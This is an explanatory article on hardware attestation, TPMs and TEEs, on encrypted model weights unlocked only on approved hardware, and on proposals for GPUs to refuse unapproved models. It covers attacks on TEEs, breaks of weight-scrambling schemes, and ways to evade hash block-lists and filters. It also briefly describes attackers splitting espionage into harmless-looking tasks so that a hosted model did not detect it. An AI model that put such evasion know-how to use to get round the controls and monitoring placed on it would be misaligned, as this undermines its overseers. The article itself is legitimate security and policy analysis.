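Someone who has a model's weights can retrain the model on their own computer, however carefully the developer built in limits. Some proposals would therefore have the computer prove to a remote party what software it is running. This is hard to do with software alone, because a tampered program can send a false answer. The usual solution is to have separate hardware record what software the computer runs, starting before anything that could interfere with the record has run.

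On a PC, that hardware is the trusted platform module (TPM), which may be a small chip on the motherboard or code that runs in a protected mode of the main processor. In both designs, the TPM has its own memory, which the rest of the computer can reach only through a fixed set of commands. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, writes the standard and issued the latest version in March 2026, according to its *TPM 2.0 Library*.

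### From power-on to a record

When the computer powers on, the processor first runs a short piece of start-up code that the manufacturer has made hard to change. This code hashes the rest of the firmware (the built-in software that prepares the hardware) and sends the hash to the TPM before running it. The firmware then does the same for the bootloader, which loads the operating system, and the bootloader does the same for the kernel, the operating system's core. Engineers call each hash a measurement.

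The order matters because the firmware sends the TPM a hash of the bootloader before the bootloader runs. An altered bootloader may then send a false hash for the kernel, but it can't erase its own hash from the TPM.

The TPM folds each measurement into a register, a slot of fixed size, by this rule:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The registers that record start-up reset to zero each time the computer restarts. After that, software can add measurements but cannot set a register to a chosen value. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that measurements can't be removed because the hash can't be reversed.

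Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses three-digit measurements and a simplified H. Each update joins the register's value and the new measurement into one number, divides it by 997 and keeps the remainder. Suppose the firmware's measurement is 412, the bootloader's is 785 and the kernel's is 236. The register starts at 000, and the firmware's measurement changes it to 412. Joining 412 and 785 gives 412,785, which leaves a remainder of 27. Joining 027 and 236 gives 27,236, which leaves 317. Now suppose someone replaces the bootloader with one whose measurement is 140.

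| Component | Original measurement | Register afterwards | Measurement with the new bootloader | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader | 785 | 027 | 140 | 379 |
| Kernel | 236 | 317 | 236 | 376 |

The kernel is the same in both cases, but the register ends at 376 instead of 317 because each value depends on all the earlier ones.

With this toy hash, a false measurement could hide the change. If the new bootloader reported the kernel as 177 instead of 236, the register would end at 317 again, and anyone can work out the 177 with a little arithmetic. Nobody knows a practical way to find the equivalent number for SHA-256, and the scheme depends on that.

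A final value of 376 shows that something has changed but not what, so the computer also keeps an ordinary log of the individual measurements. Software can alter the log, but anyone checking it can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the value in the register. If the two match, they can rely on the entries and examine each one.

The log also makes it much easier to list approved software. If the firmware, bootloader and kernel each have ten acceptable versions, a list of acceptable final values needs 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 entries, while a list of acceptable measurements to check the log against needs only 30. Real computers record far more than three components. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events*, part of the documentation for a secure-networking program, shows a log of 136 measured events from one Linux machine.

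### The report and how a verifier checks it

Suppose a company lets laptops onto its network only if they booted with approved software. When a laptop tries to connect, the company's server sends it a fresh random number. The TPM signs a message containing that number and the register values, and the laptop returns the signed message with its log. Without the random number, someone could save a good report, alter the laptop and then send the old report again.

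The server in this example is the verifier, the party that judges the evidence. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for such reports: the signature must trace back through a chain of certificates to the hardware's manufacturer, the measurements must match values the verifier trusts, and the random number must be fresh.

Each TPM has a unique endorsement key, and the manufacturer normally supplies a certificate for it. If the TPM signed every report with this key, anyone who collected the reports could follow one computer from network to network. So the TPM creates separate attestation keys for signing reports. To certify one, an outside authority encrypts a challenge that a TPM can decrypt only if it holds both the endorsement key and the new attestation key. If the TPM answers correctly, the authority issues a certificate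 that lets later verifiers confirm the attestation key is in a genuine TPM without learning which one.

The TPM also will not use an attestation key to sign outside data that looks like one of its own reports. Otherwise, malware on the laptop could write a false report and have the TPM sign it.

These checks cannot test their own starting point, which engineers call the root of trust. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) defines this as a component that people have to trust because they cannot detect its misbehaviour. In practice, the verifier relies on the manufacturer's assurance that the start-up code and the TPM work properly. Someone who could make the manufacturer certify a false key could produce reports that pass verification but describe software that was never running.

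### Refusing, recording and sealing

Measured boot, the process described so far, doesn't stop a computer from starting. If the computer loads malware, the TPM records the malware's hash like any other and will later sign an accurate report of it.

With secure boot, the firmware checks the signature on each piece of boot software and starts the computer only if the signatures are good, as Microsoft's *Secure Boot* explains. This requires no report or remote party. Whoever controls the list of accepted keys decides in advance what may start, whereas measured boot leaves the decision to whoever reads the report later.

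Secure boot and measured boot can give different results for the same software. Suppose the replacement bootloader in the example is an old version with a known flaw, properly signed by its maker. Secure boot will accept it unless it is on a list of revoked software. Measured boot will still produce 376, and a verifier expecting 317 will detect the mismatch.

With sealed storage, the TPM releases a secret only when its registers hold chosen values. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, uses the TPM this way. Microsoft says BitLocker decrypts a disk only if the measurements show that the system booted as expected. A disk whose key was sealed to the value 317 would stay locked if the register held 376, even with no internet connection. The Trusted Computing Group calls this implicit attestation, because a device that can use the secret must be in the right state.

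Sealing can also lock out the owner, since a legitimate firmware update changes the measurements too. The owner therefore needs a recovery key, or software that reseals the secret before the update. The TPM also doesn't protect any unencrypted copy of the files that the owner has already made on another disk.

### Protected areas inside processors

A TPM's report covers the software that started the computer, which includes an entire operating system. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code, and a serious flaw in any of them could expose whatever the computer is working on. A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces the amount of software people have to trust. It is a part of the processor that runs a program in isolation from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The operating system can stop the program but can't read its memory, which the processor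 encrypts.

The main customers have been companies that rent computers in the cloud and don't want the cloud company's staff to see their data. Intel's earlier design, SGX, protected single applications, and developers had to write software specially for it. Current designs protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so customers can move existing programs into it with few changes. Intel calls its version Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), AMD calls its version Secure Encrypted Virtualization-Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP), and Arm has a similar design.

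Attestation works much as it does with a TPM. The processor hashes the software it loads into the TEE and signs a report containing the hash. The program inside can add data to the report, typically a fresh random number from the verifier and a public key. The verifier encrypts its messages with that key, so only the program described in the report can read them. If the report did not include the key, the machine's operator could forward a genuine report from the TEE and then read the messages outside it.

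Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors, or GPUs, which have their own memory. Nvidia introduced its version of a trusted execution environment (TEE), called Confidential Computing, with the H100 and kept it in the later Blackwell chips. The GPU uses its own key to sign a report on its identity and firmware. Software in the main processor's TEE checks that report before sending encrypted data to the GPU. The report doesn't identify the AI model, so a developer who wants to prove which model is running needs software inside the TEE that hashes the weights as it loads them.

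An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 16-bit form of GLM-5.2, which is 1,506 gigabytes, would need at least 19 of them. Protecting a model this large also means protecting the connections between chips. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin system would extend Confidential Computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs.

TEEs make programs slower and more expensive to run, by amounts that vary a lot. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an AI agent and its safety filter inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud. Generating and filtering responses took 25% to 38% longer. Producing an attestation report took about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 0.005 seconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the small one that would have been enough without the TEE, mainly because the TEE needed more memory. The agent sent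 its requests to models running elsewhere, so these figures don't cover running a large model inside a TEE.

### What the verifier can withhold

A verifier that receives a bad report cannot stop a program on the device, so someone has to act on the result. The Trusted Computing Group's draft *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026) describes attestation as one layer of security, with authorisation and access enforcement as separate layers above it.

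When a device fails attestation, the party that requested the check usually refuses to deal with it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document for internet engineers by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the examples of a bank that won't transact with a suspect system and a healthcare system that won't send it medical records. A network can also give the device reduced access. In another of the document's examples, a manufacturer releases an AI model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that passes.

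Each of these organisations has something the device needs. Attestation does not block anything by itself, so it gives power only to a party that can withhold something, such as a key, a service or a network connection.

Ordinary users can also insist on attestation, because they can withhold their data until a service provides it. Many people reach AI models through a relay, a service that passes their requests to several providers and can read and alter everything it passes. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a relay that handles the readable text only inside a TEE. A small program on the user's computer sends no request until it has verified the TEE's report.

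Anyone who already holds a model's weights in readable form can run them without a verifier's approval. For example, someone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and has a large enough server could ignore a verifier's demand for a report, or send one that failed, and the model would run exactly as before.

A verifier's refusal has less effect when the user has other options. A cloud company could require an attestation report before renting out a GPU, but customers who didn't want to provide one would look for a company that doesn't require it. A refusal also has more effect if the verifier can repeat it. A company that runs a service can cut off a device at the next failed check, but if it has given the device a key and someone has copied the key elsewhere, a later refusal achieves very little.

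A manufacturer can also build a device so that it needs permission to keep working. Birkholz and colleagues describe a hardware watchdog, a timer in a protected part of a computer that forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh evidence that the system is healthy. It is meant to defeat malware that stops a computer from rebooting and installing updates. A verifier can interrupt a computer remotely this way, but only if the computer has such a timer and its owner can't disable it. A TPM alone doesn't make an ordinary PC depend on a verifier to keep running.

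### What a valid report doesn't show

Even a genuine report from sound hardware proves "code identity, not benignity", as Xie and colleagues put it. The report identifies the software, which may still be harmful or badly written.

Jin and colleagues tested their system for proving to users that a safety filter had run. They tampered with the filter's code, the report or the agent's response, and the checks caught all 210 attempts. But the filter itself, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test. When it missed one, the user would still have received a valid report that the filter had run. The filter's code also had to be public so that users could check its hash, which lets a dishonest developer practise getting around it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise such a report as proof of safety.

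A verifier learns something from a matching hash only if someone has read the source code and confirmed that it produces exactly that program. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part of their relay to 851 lines partly for this reason. They planted ten faults in it and had two AI coding agents review it; one found eight and the other found all ten. The software that runs a large model is much longer and changes often, so it takes far more work to review. Reviewers must also check that the measurement covers everything that affects how the program behaves. If the program reads a settings file that nobody hashed, an operator can change its behaviour without changing the report.

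A report also describes the device's software at a past moment, and the Trusted Computing Group calls this evidence stale as soon as that software has changed. If a verifier checks once a day and a change comes at a random moment, 12 hours will pass on average before the next check. More frequent checks shorten the delay, but only for changes that affect a measurement. If an attacker takes over a kernel that is already running, the start-up registers keep their earlier values, and the TPM will go on signing them.

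An attestation report also covers only the system that produced it. An operator with 100 servers could supply acceptable reports for 99 and never mention the last. One server can also run an attested virtual machine beside an unattested one, and neither can see inside the other. A person with an approved laptop may have the same model on a desktop computer. To conclude that nobody is running a model, a verifier would need a complete list of the machines able to run it, and attestation can't supply that.

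### When the device's owner is the attacker

Attestation fails if someone extracts the secret keys from the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from commercial TEEs. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on current Intel and AMD server processors that requires physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000. The team obtained attestation keys from Intel machines and could then forge reports that passed verification. They also used the attack to undermine Nvidia's GPU attestation. In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA centre in Germany published StackWarp, an attack on AMD processors that needs only software. A machine's operator could use it to recover a private key from a supposedly protected virtual machine.

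AMD issued updates to fix StackWarp. In response to TEE.fail, Intel and AMD instead said that their products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable for the customers they had in mind. A hospital that rents a server can expect the cloud company to lock the building, and worries more about a dishonest administrator or a software flaw. Xie and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from their security claims, and Jin and colleagues assume that Amazon's system measures the code correctly.

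Attestation is much less reassuring when a verifier wants to restrict the device's owner, who can keep the device for months, open it and buy others to practise attacks on. Updates also help less. Rohlf (2024), writing about proposals to put such controls in AI chips, points out that they are hard to patch when an adversary has the hardware, and expects a well-funded state to find and use any flaw.

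Rohlf acknowledges that the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate protected processor, has largely held up against attack in recent years, but expects a government trying to escape export controls to invest far more than anyone has spent on unlocking iPhones. Good hardware may well stop most individual owners but not a government.

The cost of repeating an attack matters as much as the cost of the first one. Suppose a flaw takes $100,000 to find. If the same attack software then works on 10,000 devices, the cost is $10 per device. If each device also needs $1,000 of laboratory work, the total rises from $100,000 to $10.1 million. Rohlf argues that designers should make an attacker's costs rise at least in proportion to the number of devices, as in the second case.

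Verifiers can respond to a break by rejecting stolen keys and outdated firmware, but they first have to find out about the theft. If the flaw affects a whole generation of processors, rejecting them all would cut off many honest owners. The damage depends on what the verifier was withholding. If it was access to a service, the attacker can use the service until someone notices. If the verifier has given the same secret to every approved device, one successful attacker can publish it.

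## Encrypted weights that unlock only on approved hardware

A developer can encrypt a model's weights, let customers store the files wherever they like, and leave the key with a key broker, a service that checks attestation reports and releases the key only to a trusted execution environment (TEE) running approved software. Customers can't read the weights they hold. If the permission to use the key also expires, the developer can stop the model months after delivering it.

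Demand for hardware-locked weights is mostly commercial. A hospital may want to run a model on its own servers so that patient records never leave the building, while the developer doesn't want to give its product away. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a description of one company's system, explains the developer's concern that a customer who received readable weights could copy them and stop paying.

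Software alone can't enforce such an arrangement. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) consider a program that runs the model only after checking a signed permission. Anyone who can read the program can find that check and delete it. They show that indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works, could in theory mix the check into the model so thoroughly that nobody could separate them. But nobody can yet apply it to anything close to the size of a language model. The version they built relies on deterrence instead. The owner hides fingerprints in the model to detect unauthorised use afterwards, and users stand to lose money if they break the rules.

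### How the Weight Custody Manifest works

In September 2026, OPAQUE, which sells software for running AI inside TEEs, released a standard for locked weights called the Weight Custody Manifest. Anyone may implement it, though it is still a preview. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explained it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

Suppose a developer licenses a model to a bank. A file called the manifest identifies the weights and sets the conditions for unlocking them, including the hashes of the approved software and the evidence the hardware must provide. The developer signs the manifest, and so does the custodian, the organisation that runs the key broker. The broker keeps its own record of which manifest applies, so that the bank can't substitute a laxer one signed with its own keys.

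When the bank starts the model, the software in the TEE gets a single-use challenge from the broker and creates a new key pair. The processor then signs a report that covers the challenge, the hash of the running software and the new public key. If the policy requires a GPU, the GPU must also supply evidence. A sensible policy for a large model would require this evidence, because the readable weights spend most of their time in the GPU's memory.

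The broker verifies the report, compares the software's hash with the manifest's approved list and checks for revocations. If all three checks pass, the broker encrypts the model's key with the public key from the report, so that only that running program can decrypt it. The program then uses the model's key to decrypt the weights inside protected memory and starts answering requests.

That permission is temporary, and the program has to renew it at set intervals. If it fails to, the standard requires it to stop serving and wipe the key. The custodian can therefore withdraw the model by refusing the next renewal. Nobody needs to find or delete the encrypted files, because they are useless without the key. Refusing one key can disable every locked copy, so the custodian doesn't have to get each holder to delete the model, as it would with ordinary copies.

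More frequent renewal makes a withdrawal take effect sooner, but it also means that a broker breakdown stops more servers. Suppose that each server must renew once an hour, that the deadlines are spread evenly, and that no server renews early. A withdrawal then takes effect after half an hour on average, but a 30-minute breakdown stops about half the servers. With daily renewal, the same breakdown would stop only about 2% of them, but a withdrawal would take 12 hours on average and up to 24. Servers that renew well before their deadline would keep running through short breakdowns, though a long one would still stop them all.

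Renewal also needs a clock that the customer can't set back. The Agentic AI Foundation article leaves it to whoever installs the system to find a suitable time source and connect the renewal check to the software that answers requests. It also warns that changing a program's recorded status to "expired" doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory.

### What OPAQUE has tested

The standard comes with 91 automated checks across four levels, and the reference software passes them all. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that these checks use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. They test whether the software makes the right decision about a given attestation report, but not whether real hardware can keep the weights secret.

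Siddique's public demonstration has the same limit. It made two requests, one with the approved software hash and one with a different hash. The broker released a key for the first and refused the second because its hash wasn't on the list. The key was a placeholder, and the demonstration used neither a TEE nor a model.

OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, using an Nvidia H100, and separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE also reported that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. This is useful evidence that others can reproduce the software, but little evidence about whether an attacker could extract the weights.

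All of these results come from OPAQUE, which has a commercial interest in them because it sells the confidential computing that companies need to adopt the standard. The company raised $24 million at a $300 million valuation, according to Intel Capital's *OPAQUE Raises $24M Series B at $300M Valuation*. Siddique describes the 91 checks as a self-test rather than independent certification, and says other organisations need to implement the format.

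Confidential AI built a similar system without OPAQUE. Its attestation report covered a whole server, including the software that starts other programs, but not the programs that started later. Two programs on one server therefore had the same report, and either could have requested the other's key. The company had to give each program its own identity so that the broker would refuse a program with different code or different startup settings.

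Anthropic has published design principles for using TEEs on servers that run hosted models, to protect customers' data and the weights. That problem would be somewhat easier, because Anthropic can choose who has physical access to the machines.

### Locks for personal devices

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes a licence tied to a single device, for selling locked models to millions of people with laptops rather than to customers such as banks. When the owner registers the device, it sends the developer an attestation report. The developer's server checks the report and returns the decryption key, encrypted so that only that device's secure hardware can open it. Someone who copies the model and the licence to another computer can't use either. The paper doesn't report a test of this licence, and Vinjam has patents pending on several parts of the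 wider design.

The proposal accepts a TPM as sufficient hardware. A TPM can guard a key, but it can't run a model or hide the main memory from the computer's owner. Once the TPM released the key, the decrypted weights would be in ordinary memory, where an owner with full control of the operating system could copy them. The licence as described also has no expiry date. Vinjam and Narukulla promote local models partly because they keep working when the vendor's service is down, and requiring frequent licence renewal would remove much of that advantage.

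Another approach alters the model so that it gives good answers only when used with a secret key in the device. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) discusses one such scheme, HPNN, from 2020. A copy of the locked model is meant to be useless on any other device. But in 2024 researchers reported that they had recovered information about the key from the locked weights, the model's design and its answers to queries, without reading the key from the hardware. The lock may still stop someone who copies the file without studying it.

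A third group of schemes tries to make up for the small, slow TEEs in ordinary devices. The TEE scrambles the weights and gives them to an ordinary GPU, which does the heavy multiplication. The TEE then unscrambles the results. For this to work, the GPU's answer must contain the right result in a form that the TEE can recover cheaply:

recover(*X* × scrambled *W*) = *X* × *W*

Here *X* is the data going into one layer of the model and *W* is that layer's weights. The simplest scrambling shuffles the columns of *W*, so the results come out in the wrong order and the TEE has to reorder them. A thorough scrambling would add a random number to every weight, but undoing that would take the TEE as much work as doing the whole multiplication itself. So designers use scramblings with a simple structure, which attackers can exploit.

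Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, broke a design that saves time by reusing a small stock of secret random numbers. Even assuming a perfect TEE, they recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes, and of one layer of a 405-billion-parameter model in about 101 minutes. At those speeds, working through the layers one at a time would take a little over three hours for the smaller model, which has 32 layers, and about nine days for the larger, which has 126. Adding more secret random numbers slowed the attack but did not stop it.

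The attackers' stolen copy of the 8-billion-parameter model produced 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version, and scored exactly the same on a mathematics test. A customer would therefore have had a reason to break the lock even if the licence had been free.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that several published scrambling schemes share one weakness. On average, their attack produced models 1.45 times as accurate as those made by fine-tuning the protected model's public base model on 1% of the training data. Someone with the unprotected weights would have reached 1.46 times, so the scrambling gave almost no protection. The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

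Zhou and colleagues also designed a stronger scrambling method that brought the attacker back down to 1.00. But they tested it only against the existing attack, without adapting that attack to the new defence, and they don't claim it is secure in general.

Neither study is evidence against the Weight Custody Manifest when it runs on a GPU with its own protected memory, a setup that Zhou and colleagues explicitly excluded. But few personal devices have such a GPU, so for now the stronger kind of lock suits data centres, and developers could put the weaker kinds on laptops and phones.

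### How a locked model gets out

Approved software can leak the weights. If it has a function for exporting a model, perhaps for backups, the customer can use that function inside a genuine TEE, and the broker will still release the key because the software's hash matches the expected one. Someone therefore has to review the software for every way the weights could leave, and review it again after each update. An old version with a known leak has to come off the approved list, so every customer still using it must upgrade before the next renewal.

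Software that never exports the weights still gives answers, and a customer can train another model on them. Cheng and colleagues put a bound on how many answers would be enough to imitate the model, under idealised assumptions:

*N* ≥ *C* × (*d* + log(1/*δ*)) ÷ *ε*²

*N* is the number of answers, *d* measures how complicated the model is, *ε* is the error the imitator will tolerate, *δ* is the acceptable chance of failure and *C* is a constant. Halving the tolerated error roughly quadruples the bound on the number of answers. The formula shows that no lock can be perfect if customers can ask unlimited questions. It leaves out how much computing the imitation would take, so it doesn't show that anyone could copy a leading model this way in practice. Hosted models have the same problem, but a host can watch for suspicious patterns of questions, which is harder when the questions never leave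 the customer's building.

Offline use weakens revocation. A submarine or a remote clinic may have no connection for weeks, so its permission to run the model has to last for weeks, and the developer can't withdraw the model in the meantime. Stopping a device can also be dangerous. Oesch and colleagues cite a healthy drone and a heart monitor, and say that operators need to decide in advance what a disconnected device may go on doing. If somebody might misuse the model, a long offline permission also gives them time to attack the hardware undisturbed.

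Everyone in the scheme has to trust the chip maker, and the broker can't distinguish reports signed with a stolen hardware key from real ones until somebody revokes that key. Customers must also buy or rent approved hardware, and they can't move the model to a cheaper chip that the manifest doesn't list.

The most serious limit is that one readable copy is enough. Suppose that each customer has a 0.1% chance of extracting the weights in a given year, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of 1,000 customers succeeds is:

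1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

The chance that somebody decrypts the weights would be about 1% with ten customers and practically 100% with a million. A flaw in a widely used processor would make this worse, because many customers could exploit it at once. Encrypting each customer's copy with a different key doesn't help, because every copy decrypts to the same weights.

After a leak, the model circulates like any other open-weight model, whatever its licence terms. The broker can still refuse renewals, but this stops only the customers who kept to the rules. Oesch and colleagues likewise point out that revocation can cut off future keys and updates but can't bring back weights already extracted. A developer could give each customer a slightly different copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. That might deter a bank, which has a contract and a reputation to lose, much more than an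 anonymous buyer.

### Whether a locked model is still open

An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) defines open-weight models as ones that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure. A locked model meets only the first condition. Anyone could download the encrypted files, but running them requires approved hardware and continuing permission, and people can inspect or modify the model only in ways the approved software allows. Cheng and colleagues call their version "open-access", a fair term as long as nobody confuses it with "open-weight".

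| | Hosted model | Locked weights | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | The provider's servers | Approved hardware, including the customer's | Any machine with enough memory |
| Can the developer stop it? | Yes, at once | Yes, when permission lapses | No |
| Does the provider see requests? | Usually | Only if the software reports them | No |
| Can users study and change the weights? | No | Only through approved software | Yes |
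| Does it outlast its developer? | No | Only if the custodian keeps renewing | Yes |

Locking the weights would greatly hinder researchers, who study open-weight models by looking inside them, removing parts and retraining them. Much of what people know about how safeguards fail comes from this work. A developer could approve a program for fine-tuning, and the manifest's checks do cover models derived from a locked one. But the developer would still decide which changes people may make, and would probably refuse the experiments most likely to embarrass it.

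Businesses using a locked model would depend on its publisher even if they ran it on their own machines. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through online interfaces, and recommends open weights as a way out of that dependence. If the US government sent the custodian of a locked model an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, a copy running in a German hospital could stop within a day. A contract might require the custodian to keep renewing if the developer went bankrupt, but it couldn't easily require the custodian to disobey its own government.

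For the customer, though, a locked model is better than a hosted one. The customer's data can stay in-house, and the developer can't secretly replace the model, because the manifest identifies the exact weights. A company that has spent months testing a model for medical use could be sure it was still running the same one.

A developer that distributes encrypted weights instead of hosting its model gains customers who aren't allowed to send their data elsewhere, and it doesn't have to run the servers. But people with physical access to the hardware have time to take it apart and try to extract the weights, and the developer loses most of its ability to notice misuse.

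Encrypted weights let the developer keep the income, the power to withdraw the model and the filters that it would lose in an open release. The approved software could include a filter, and the broker would refuse the key to any version without it. Anthropic has suggested a similar rule for its own servers, where the model would run only with a signature from a safety classifier. The developer gives up the usual benefits of open release, including free improvements by strangers and the wide adoption that comes from letting anyone use the model without permission.

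Locking makes most sense for a model that the developer would otherwise have kept on its own servers. It can't control weights that are already public, and it does little to limit what people can do with AI if they can soon download an equally good model without a lock.

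## Making personal devices refuse unapproved models

A computer could stop its owner from running a readable copy of a model only if it could recognise the model and the owner couldn't disable or bypass the check. Ordinary personal computers don't do this, but companies and legislators have tried similar controls on phones, games, copiers, graphics cards and 3D printers.

### Block-lists and allow-lists

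A device with a block-list refuses the listed models and runs all others, while one with an allow-list runs only approved models, usually those signed by an accepted authority.

The simplest block-list contains the hash of each banned file. Suppose a government banned Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion weights. Changing the last bit of a single 16-bit weight alters that weight by less than 1%, which no user will notice, but it gives the file a new hash. Anyone could make 27 billion different files this way by changing just one weight in each. Fine-tuning and quantising also change the file's hash, even when nobody is trying to evade the list. The quantised 4-bit version fits on most laptops, so the list would miss many of the copies that people run at home.

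The device could compare the weights themselves with those of banned models, as a hosting website can, and an altered copy would usually still look very similar to the original. But the person running the model also chooses the program that loads it, and that program can store the weights in a different order or a scrambled form. Antivirus software faces the same problem and works fairly well by combining a list of known malicious programs with rules for spotting suspicious behaviour. But the computer's owner wants antivirus software to succeed, and malicious programs often behave differently from ordinary ones, whereas a banned model does the same arithmetic as a permitted one.

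An allow-list blocks altered copies of a model because they have no valid signature, but it blocks harmless changes for the same reason. Spending one hour reviewing each of Qwen's 170,000 derivatives would take one person 85 years, at 2,000 hours a year. A researcher who fine-tunes a model twenty times in a day would need twenty approvals. Training would be impossible on a device that strictly enforced the rule, since every training step produces new, unsigned weights. The device could let owners sign their own models, but then an owner could sign a banned one.

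To enforce an allow-list of models, a device also needs an allow-list of programs. Running a model mostly involves multiplication, which games, photo editors and weather simulations also do. A competent programmer can write software to run a language model in several hundred lines of code, and the model file doesn't need a label identifying it as a model. To stop that, the device would have to refuse every unapproved program, including those its owner wrote.

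### Where the check could sit

A computer has several layers of software between the user and the chip, and a check could go in any of them.

| Place | What a check there can see | How an owner might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The model's file, every prompt and every answer | Use another application |
| Operating system | Which programs run and which files they open | Install another operating system, or use a permitted program that can run other code |
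| Graphics driver | Blocks of numbers going to the GPU, and the calculations requested | Keep an old driver, or run the model on the main processor |
| Chip | Numbers in memory and individual operations | Use another chip |

The application has access to the most useful information but is the easiest to replace. Several popular programs for running open-weight models are open source, so anyone can delete a check and rebuild the program.

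An operating system can refuse unsigned programs, but it has trouble controlling the scripts that a signed program runs. Python, a programming language that most AI researchers use, is a signed program on many computers. If the operating system allows Python, it also allows any script the user gives it, unless Python itself checks scripts against the list of approved code.

The graphics driver, which passes work from programs to the GPU, may receive a model in pieces, in any order, and with no file name. The GPU itself receives even less information about the original file. To check a signature on a large model, it would need to hash all the weights, but they may be split among several chips. A check built into the chip is hard to remove, but the chip has little information about what the numbers it processes are for.

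A manufacturer could combine these checks by extending secure boot, so that the approved operating system would run only approved programs, and those programs would load only approved models. iPhones already work this way, except that they don't restrict which models a program loads. PC owners would lose a great deal of freedom if their computers had the same restrictions.

### The proposal for certified models

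In August 2026 a post titled *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposed that GPUs should refuse to load a model unless it came with proof that it met a safety standard. Its author worried that people could carry out large cyberattacks using open-weight models run without a host's filters and monitoring. The author saw GPUs as a good bottleneck because they are scarce and the largest models depend on them.

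The author compared the idea to the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. Browsers warn visitors about sites without a valid certificate, so nearly every serious site gets one. But a website certificate shows only that the site controls its address, which an authority can check automatically, so a fraudulent shop can get one too. Certifying that a model is safe is much harder. The author acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and left open who would issue the certificates.

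The author suggested instead certifying that a model is unaltered. GPUs would accept developers' original releases, on the assumption that these have decent safeguards, and refuse versions fine-tuned for harmful purposes. But GPUs would also refuse quantised copies unless the developer signed those too, and people can misuse a model without altering it.

The author gave a good example of such misuse in a reply to andrekramermsc, a blogger with a related plan. Attackers had used one of Anthropic's hosted models for espionage by splitting the work into tasks that each looked harmless. The model didn't detect the attack, and Anthropic discovered it only by analysing activity across many sessions. A certified model on a private GPU could be misused in the same way, with nobody monitoring its activity.

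The post also raised the problem of researchers and hobbyists with harmless fine-tuned models. As a concession, its author suggested requiring certificates only for very powerful models, such as those that reach ASL-3, a level at which Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger protections. But a GPU can't determine how capable a model is from its weights, so it would have to rely on a label. If it runs unlabelled models, people can remove the label from a dangerous one, and if it refuses unlabelled models, the harmless ones need certificates after all. A limit based on size would be easier to apply, but would miss a small model that was unusually good at attacking software.

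The author wanted Nvidia to put the check in the next version of CUDA, its closed software for running programs on its GPUs. New GPUs tend to need recent versions of CUDA, so the check would spread as people bought them. Someone who replied recommended building the check into the chip instead, as Apple does with its checks on software, but warned that Nvidia's security hardware was much less tested than Apple's and probably had a flaw that experts could find with enough work.

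The author had also built a prototype using the trusted execution environment in AMD's processors, partly because Nvidia's code is closed. But AMD's processors can also run programs outside that environment, so such a prototype can show that a check works, but not that every model would have to go through it.

The author considered the commercial questions harder than the technical ones. Nvidia makes money from demand for its GPUs, so it has a commercial reason not to limit what customers can run on them. An earlier post, *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, which did not try to control consumer hardware, cynically suggested that Nvidia might welcome expensive rules for data centres if they kept smaller competitors out. This seems less likely to persuade Nvidia to restrict consumer cards, since customers who want to run unapproved models could buy a computer from Apple or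 a card from AMD.

Andrekramermsc would use a similar check for nearly the opposite purpose. Chips would refuse unpublished weights, which would make it harder to develop powerful models in secret. When someone asked how difficult this would be to enforce on all hardware, the reply was that it would be "a huge undertaking" and could start with confirming that a running model matched the published one. It would be much easier to persuade people to accept that first step, because users benefit from knowing whether the models match.

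### Checks with a service behind them

Attestation works best when the checker can withhold something, as with the device checks that have lasted on Android phones and in online games. Android apps can use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether a phone is genuine and unmodified. Google Wallet and banking apps use it to detect tampering, according to Slashdot's *Chrome Not Proceeding With Web Integrity API* (2023). Owners can still modify their phones, but they may lose access to the bank's app, since the bank controls the account.

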